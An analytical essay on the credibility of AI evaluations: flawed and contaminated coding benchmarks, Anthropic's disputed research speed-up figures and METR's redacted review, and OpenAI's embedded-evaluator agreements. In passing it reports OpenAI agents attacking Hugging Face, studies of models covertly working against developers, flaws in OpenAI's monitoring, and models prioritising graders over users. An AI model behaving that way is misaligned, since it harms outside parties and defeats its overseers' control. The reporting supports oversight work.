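OpenAI had a good reason to repair SWE-bench, the test from which it built SWE-bench Verified. University researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report or request along with the project's code, and has to write a change that resolves it. The project's own tests, which the model cannot see, then check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else.

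Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, the model had to reproduce a warning message word for word, though the developers had settled the wording in a discussion the model never saw. OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, and a test with many impossible tasks could make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company, working with the original researchers, hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked 500 of the rest.

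OpenAI's own GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. The new version contained a larger share of quick tasks, which could explain some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. OpenAI published the reviewers' judgements on every task, so anyone could check its choices. It also warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because all of the code was public.

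SWE-bench Verified scores soon became a regular part of product launches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic featured the score among their headline figures, and how it then spread to sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. A buyer who saw "70%" on a slide would not learn which tasks might have been in the model's training data.

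### The retirement

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company blames faulty tests and contamination.

To look for faults, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4%:

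| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the task never requested | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI chose as the most likely to be faulty, though it is easy to misquote as a figure for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every fair task and none of these 82 would score about 84%. The record was 80.9%, which left only about three points for honest improvement.

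The contamination evidence is harder to weigh. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes for a setting that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to get GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorized material. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact task text in some cases.

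OpenAI published examples of this but not how often it happened with each model, so nobody can tell how many points of any company's score came from memory. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the test "increasingly reflect" exposure during training may well be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish it.

### When a competitor is also the examiner

OpenAI competed on SWE-bench Verified the whole time it vouched for the test. When OpenAI declared the test unsound, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 80.9%. The Decoder raised the possibility of a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of rivals, especially those with open models, and OpenAI would gain if buyers stopped looking at a skewed ranking.

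The details of the audit count against this theory. OpenAI first found signs of contamination in its own models, and the faulty tests had lowered its models' scores too. The replacement it recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, came from Scale AI, a company in which OpenAI's competitor Meta holds a 49% stake. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, was also moving to SWE-Bench Pro, and wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would now track it.

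In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. It reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken. Its automated review had confirmed faults in 200 tasks, and its human reviewers had confirmed faults in 249. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

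That top score is suspiciously high. The human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% where the most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient. If the other 24.7% rejected correct work, a model relying on skill alone should have scored about 75% at most. Unless the reviewers were too strict, some models must have been guessing hidden requirements or remembering them.

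Withdrawing the recommendation went against OpenAI's interest, at least in the short term, which makes its audits more credible. I would worry more about the audits that a company competing on these tests doesn't run. OpenAI can decide which test to examine and when to announce the result, and few others can afford teams of engineers to review hundreds of tasks. Outsiders also can't fully check its verdicts. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish task-by-task labels for either audit, although it published such labels when it launched SWE-bench Verified. He argues that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail.

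Anthropic was still reporting SWE-bench Verified scores later in 2026, with a footnote about memorisation. But as public tests lose credibility, companies turn to their own. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no scores for rivals and did not explain what the test contained. A secret test is much less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot check the result.

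### Scale AI, Cognition and their tests

Scale AI and CAIS created another well-known benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. It is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. That June, Meta took a stake in Scale, and as part of the deal Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's stake can't have shaped the original questions, which predate the deal, but it could affect how Scale maintains the test or who sees the private questions. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so it had an interest in what they chose to measure even before Meta invested.

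Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The benchmark addresses a real weakness of SWE-bench by grading code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, not only on whether it passes the tests. But Cognition has a commercial interest in how buyers define good code. In November, Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the highest in a comparison Anthropic had put together. Readers of that announcement are relying on two interested parties, Cognition for the test and Anthropic for the choice of competitors.

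### Who else would pay

Hard tests are expensive because experts have to write and check them. One outsider roughly estimated from Epoch's job adverts that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed about a thousand problems, far more than Epoch delivered. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before its agreement with OpenAI. AI developers will often be the easiest funders to persuade because they have the money and an immediate use for the results.

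Governments can pay for tests instead, and the Pentagon's research agency was already running speech-recognition tests in the 1980s. Philanthropists can pay too. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a pilot set of 14 questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. But philanthropists can also have conflicts of interest. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, was an early investor in Anthropic.

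For the same project, Epoch charges companies for access to the programs that check answers, and promises to offer that access on equal terms and never exclusively. These terms keep any one developer from buying the advantage OpenAI had. Epoch would still depend on the industry for income, but losing one customer would matter less.

Using unsolved problems also removes much of the need for secrecy, because no answer key exists for a sponsor to see. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems chosen from a public list of 652 and requires models to submit proofs that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). At that budget, testing one model on the whole set costs at most $20,400, which a university or a government agency could pay without help from a developer.

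## Anthropic's figure for how much AI speeds up its own research

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research depends on records that only Anthropic holds, so outsiders cannot rerun it as they can a test like FrontierMath Erdős.

The estimate matters because faster research produces better models, which could then speed up research again. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said this might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions expect.

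### Three speed-ups from one company

A speed-up factor compares how fast work goes with AI to how fast it would go without it. At a factor of 2, a year's progress takes six months. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so the factor is an estimate, and it depends heavily on which work the estimator has in mind.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. He wrote for himself, and noted that some colleagues disagreed. If coding used to take up a share β of a researcher's time, and code output has grown by a factor *M*, a standard economic formula gives the growth in the researcher's total output:

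$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

This assumes that researchers spent half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress grows with researchers' output to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays constant, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 multiplies the pace of progress by 1.77. To double the pace, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

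So the same company could truthfully claim a speed-up of 8, 2.8 or 1.8 in the same month. All three figures also depend on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code for the same work by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers' output then increases by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow these ranges with internal data that outsiders don't have.

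### Why asking the staff doesn't settle it

That earlier trial is the best-known reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains. In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California) randomly decided, for each task, whether open-source developers could use AI. As Kwa recounts, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

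METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably speed developers up rather than slow them down. In an update the same month, METR (2026) said that participants in its follow-up study were holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The new study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the speedup.

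The gap between how fast people feel they work and how fast they actually work is still relevant. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, and METR suspected this was because the staff knew about the earlier trial. If knowing about one study can change people's answers, a company's survey of its own staff is weak evidence for a precise number.

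### The claim from February to August

Anthropic relied partly on such a survey when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how poorly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

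METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. With only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic agreed to revise the text, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case still relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

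In April, between the report and the review, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, which Kwa treats as the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. But in Anthropic's March staff survey, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. Greenblatt's formula converts that into an overall speed-up of 2.1, which is above the threshold. Anthropic evidently discounted its employees' answers, used a different method, or both, but it didn't publish its method.

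Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that models were now scoring too high on Anthropic's best tests for those tests to be very useful. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays the report's main claim that AI was making research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled the pace.

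Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

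METR was right about the wording. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. By leaving out that the true figure might be above 2, Anthropic made an uncertain result look clearly below 2, which is more reassuring to regulators.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15, the August report's cut-off date, had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

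### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the study, METR tried to determine whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models for the work. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing, but it could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased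 models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This covers only well-specified tasks, the kind with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly that score rose before and after October 2025:

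| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The interval in the first row reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

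The figure also depends on the baseline. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. For example, if the earlier pace was a quarter below normal, a true speed-up of 1.5 times would look like 2 times.

On the other hand, the unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that reading much less plausible. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

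### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

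Staff who answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence.

The doubling METR estimated does not refute Anthropic's August claim, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. The growth in AI's help then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. AI was already helping a little in the earlier period, so its full effect would be somewhat larger, perhaps close to 2. METR's central estimates are compatible with Anthropic's, and neither is precise enough to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

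Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute, but companies also use computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, when researchers' output and computing power grow at the same rate, computing power accounts for 45% of the resulting growth. If AI's share were half, the factor of 1.7 would fall to 1.3.

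This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do and isn't evidence of what it did. The extra experiments could also count as an indirect effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for them without AI. But the distinction matters for policy, because if experiments need that much computing power, governments could slow AI research by limiting computing power.

### What Anthropic removed

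Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions on the same grounds. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

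METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't assume it is alarming, as they could in Milgrom's model, because Anthropic has a plausible commercial reason to withhold both good and bad results. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

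The finding about future acceleration is among the hardest to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Policymakers therefore have to take much of the forecast on trust, though they can examine the benchmark trend behind the doubling.

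Most people saw a simpler version of the figure. AP's (2026) summary of the story was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. It didn't mention the range, the restriction to well-specified tasks or the redactions.

### Which figure would Anthropic prefer?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout this period. Tom's Hardware points out that the June figures, including the eightfold rise in code, were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public. Investors might take rapid acceleration as a sign that Anthropic will stay ahead of its rivals, but they might also worry that the acceleration will bring stricter regulation. A company selling shares also risks legal liability if its filings mislead investors.

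In early September, Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported that marketing for the flotation of about $2 trillion would begin in mid-October at the earliest. In October, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* found that Anthropic's offering was the only technology one left on the autumn calendar. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment came out, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Reportedly Retracts Nearly $70 Bln IPO Plan* (2026) reported that details of the offering had briefly reached banks before Anthropic withdrew them. Despite the headline, the agency still described the offering as planned and expected it to raise nearly $70 billion.

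Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason to welcome a high figure. In September he called on the industry to slow down, and his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also signed a statement, reproduced in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A doubling makes that request more urgent. Anthropic could support the request without giving up its lead, because it had said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

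A figure below 2, on the other hand, kept Anthropic under its own threshold and was less likely to alarm regulators. Whatever the figure, Anthropic had a reason to keep rivals from learning how it had achieved the speed-up.

None of these motives alone explains what Anthropic did. If it had only wanted to excite investors, it would have rounded its August estimate up to 2. If it had only wanted to reassure regulators, it probably would not have publicised an eightfold rise in code, or given METR the data to argue that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. The pattern fits a company that promoted large figures when little depended on them and chose cautious words for the one figure tied to its safety policy. It also fits a company that was honestly unsure, since code output and research progress are different.

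Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says legislators should want to see the full report. If they read it in confidence, competitors would learn nothing, so Anthropic would need a reason other than the commercial one it gave METR to justify withholding the redacted evidence from legislators.

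## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and the question of their independence

Until legislators can read METR's full report on Anthropic, they have to trust the evaluators who wrote it. These were embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal models and records. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in embedded evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Much of what they see will stay private, so the value of their reports to outsiders depends on the terms OpenAI set and on how independent the evaluators are.

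### The September pledges

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and the danger depends partly on how well they supervise it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The problem arose so early in development that no test of a final version could have caught it.

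In response to news of the attack, Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with the same access as its employees. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for embedded evaluators as well.

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation organisations, published its conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. It also asks that AI companies not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The forum wants each company to admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

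OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company said evaluators should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four agreements on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms and calls all four organisations good choices.

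| Evaluator | What it will examine | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix faults | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
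| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, on released models only |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR may choose its own priorities within the training run and has provisionally agreed to a second project on OpenAI's monitoring.

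Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week project, which starts in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and many records of past training and tests. The team can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

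Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models.

The second restriction is more serious. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators because some of the worst risks appear before release, but Transluce must leave out results from that stage. METR had looser terms earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved, item by item, which non-public information it could disclose. OpenAI's blanket ban at least stops the company from letting Transluce publish only the good results. But readers also can't infer anything about an internal model from Transluce's silence.

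Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its findings, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

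A refusal would be some evidence that a statement embarrasses OpenAI, but how strong depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that Apollo wants to publish 100 statements and 20 of them would embarrass OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of the embarrassing statements and 30% of the harmless ones, it refuses 16 embarrassing statements and 24 harmless ones. A refused statement then has a 40% chance of being embarrassing, up from 20%. If OpenAI refused only 5% of the harmless ones, the chance would be 80%. Readers therefore need to know how many statements OpenAI confirmed as well as how many it refused.

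Transluce can appeal disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. That committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and will also get Transluce's full, unredacted findings. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the committee has its own conflict of interest.

### Is this employee-level access?

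It isn't, and Transluce says so itself. Its announcement describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes more detailed complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This could discourage worried employees, whom evaluators would most want to hear from, because those not on the list could not raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

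By early October, OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise, and Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has reason to think badly of the company that fired him, but he and Transluce agree on the central point. The dismissals may make other employees more careful around evaluators, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them.

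OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The company presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

The evaluators knew all this when they signed. Transluce described the pilot as a first step that gives it information outside evaluators have rarely had, and plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. Apollo had already warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources,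 or if companies ignore their findings in their decisions.

I think the evaluators were right to accept the restrictions. OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in, and the public learns more from a limited report that discloses its limits than from no report. The main danger is that OpenAI gets credit for having embedded evaluators while readers overlook the restrictions.

Goodfire's role is different enough that policymakers shouldn't count it as an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that OpenAI recently considered buying is poorly placed to reassure the public about OpenAI.

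### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Transluce will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. Transluce will therefore be reporting against a standard that its own network wrote, though evaluators probably know best which conditions matter.

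AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that the developer's competitors hold in them. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

These conflict rules depend mainly on disclosure, whereas some other fields also require people with a conflict to step aside (recusal). For example, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Relevant ties include those to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion.

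### Bak-Coleman's critique

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a two-part critique of the Forum in late November and early December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry they evaluate. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman points to a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another group, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds AI safety.

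Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups funded by the companies' investors. He also applies METR's own test of whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if they knew every detail of a conflict. He mapped these connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors, so each link needs checking before anyone relies on it.

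He expected defenders to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Those steps matter because they remove a personal profit motive. But if a charity holds AI shares and funds evaluators, the money available for evaluation still rises and falls with the value of AI companies.

Some people involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by sending him AEF-1. He then wrote a second essay about its gaps, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He objects that the employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

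He gives three examples of people whose ties the question would miss:

- METR's team at Anthropic included someone who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR did tell its readers. But anyone who looked only at the checklist would not have known.
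- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. The researcher's own website mentions the consulting, and Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse Transluce of hiding it.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job, because the standard didn't ask about it.

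The most troubling conflict is that of an evaluator hoping for a job at the company, who has a clear reason to please it. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment towards an old employer, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, but removing the evaluator who hoped for a job from the work would have been safer.

Bak-Coleman's fourth example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but it would not bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

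OpenAI's agreements may do better than AEF-1 on some of this, since their protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it examined.

Bak-Coleman's two other main objections will be harder to fix. One is that AEF-1 doesn't require donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies. The other is that evaluators hope to be invited back, which disclosure can't prevent. Transluce, for example, will be writing its report on the pilot at about the time it negotiates the broader assessment planned for early 2027, and OpenAI decides how much access Transluce will get for that assessment.

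### Have these ties changed any findings?

Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. His four examples establish ties, but he doesn't identify a finding in any of them that an evaluator softened or got wrong. He is more careful in his first essay, where he says he is concerned with the structure and how the public perceives it, not with what individuals did or intended.

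Evaluators have also published findings that developers would not have chosen. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its own early-warning threshold, although a member of METR's team was discussing a job there. In October METR published a critical report on OpenAI's internal monitoring, covered in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Less than a month later OpenAI announced further work with METR, including the possible second project on monitoring, so at least in this case an evaluator kept its access after criticising the developer. Apollo, in joint work with OpenAI, found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly prioritise satisfying their graders over following users' instructions.

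These reports are good evidence against the simplest charge, that evaluators say whatever developers want. They are weaker evidence of independence in general, because evaluators can also gain from alarm. Many of the charities that Bak-Coleman describes give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a frightening report may confirm to them that the money was well spent. An evaluator that is willing to displease a developer may be less willing to disappoint these donors. Apollo and Transluce also offer tools for monitoring or analysing AI agents, which more companies will want if they worry about how their agents behave. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", presumably worries about this kind of bias too.

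Developers can also get more lenient reports without influencing evaluators, by choosing which ones to invite. Honest evaluators differ in how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous, and a developer could invite those who need the most. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that companies still either run their own safety evaluations or select the outsiders who do. OpenAI's choice of METR so soon after a critical report suggests that it wasn't looking for the most lenient evaluators, but other developers aren't obliged to choose the same way.

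The best way to find out whether ties to a developer affect an evaluator's findings would be to have two evaluators, one with ties and one without, answer the same question separately. OpenAI has mostly given its four embedded evaluators different questions. If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests for deception work well, none of the other three will have been assigned to check that conclusion.

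## Company statements about harm, from OpenAI's jobs research to Claude Mythos

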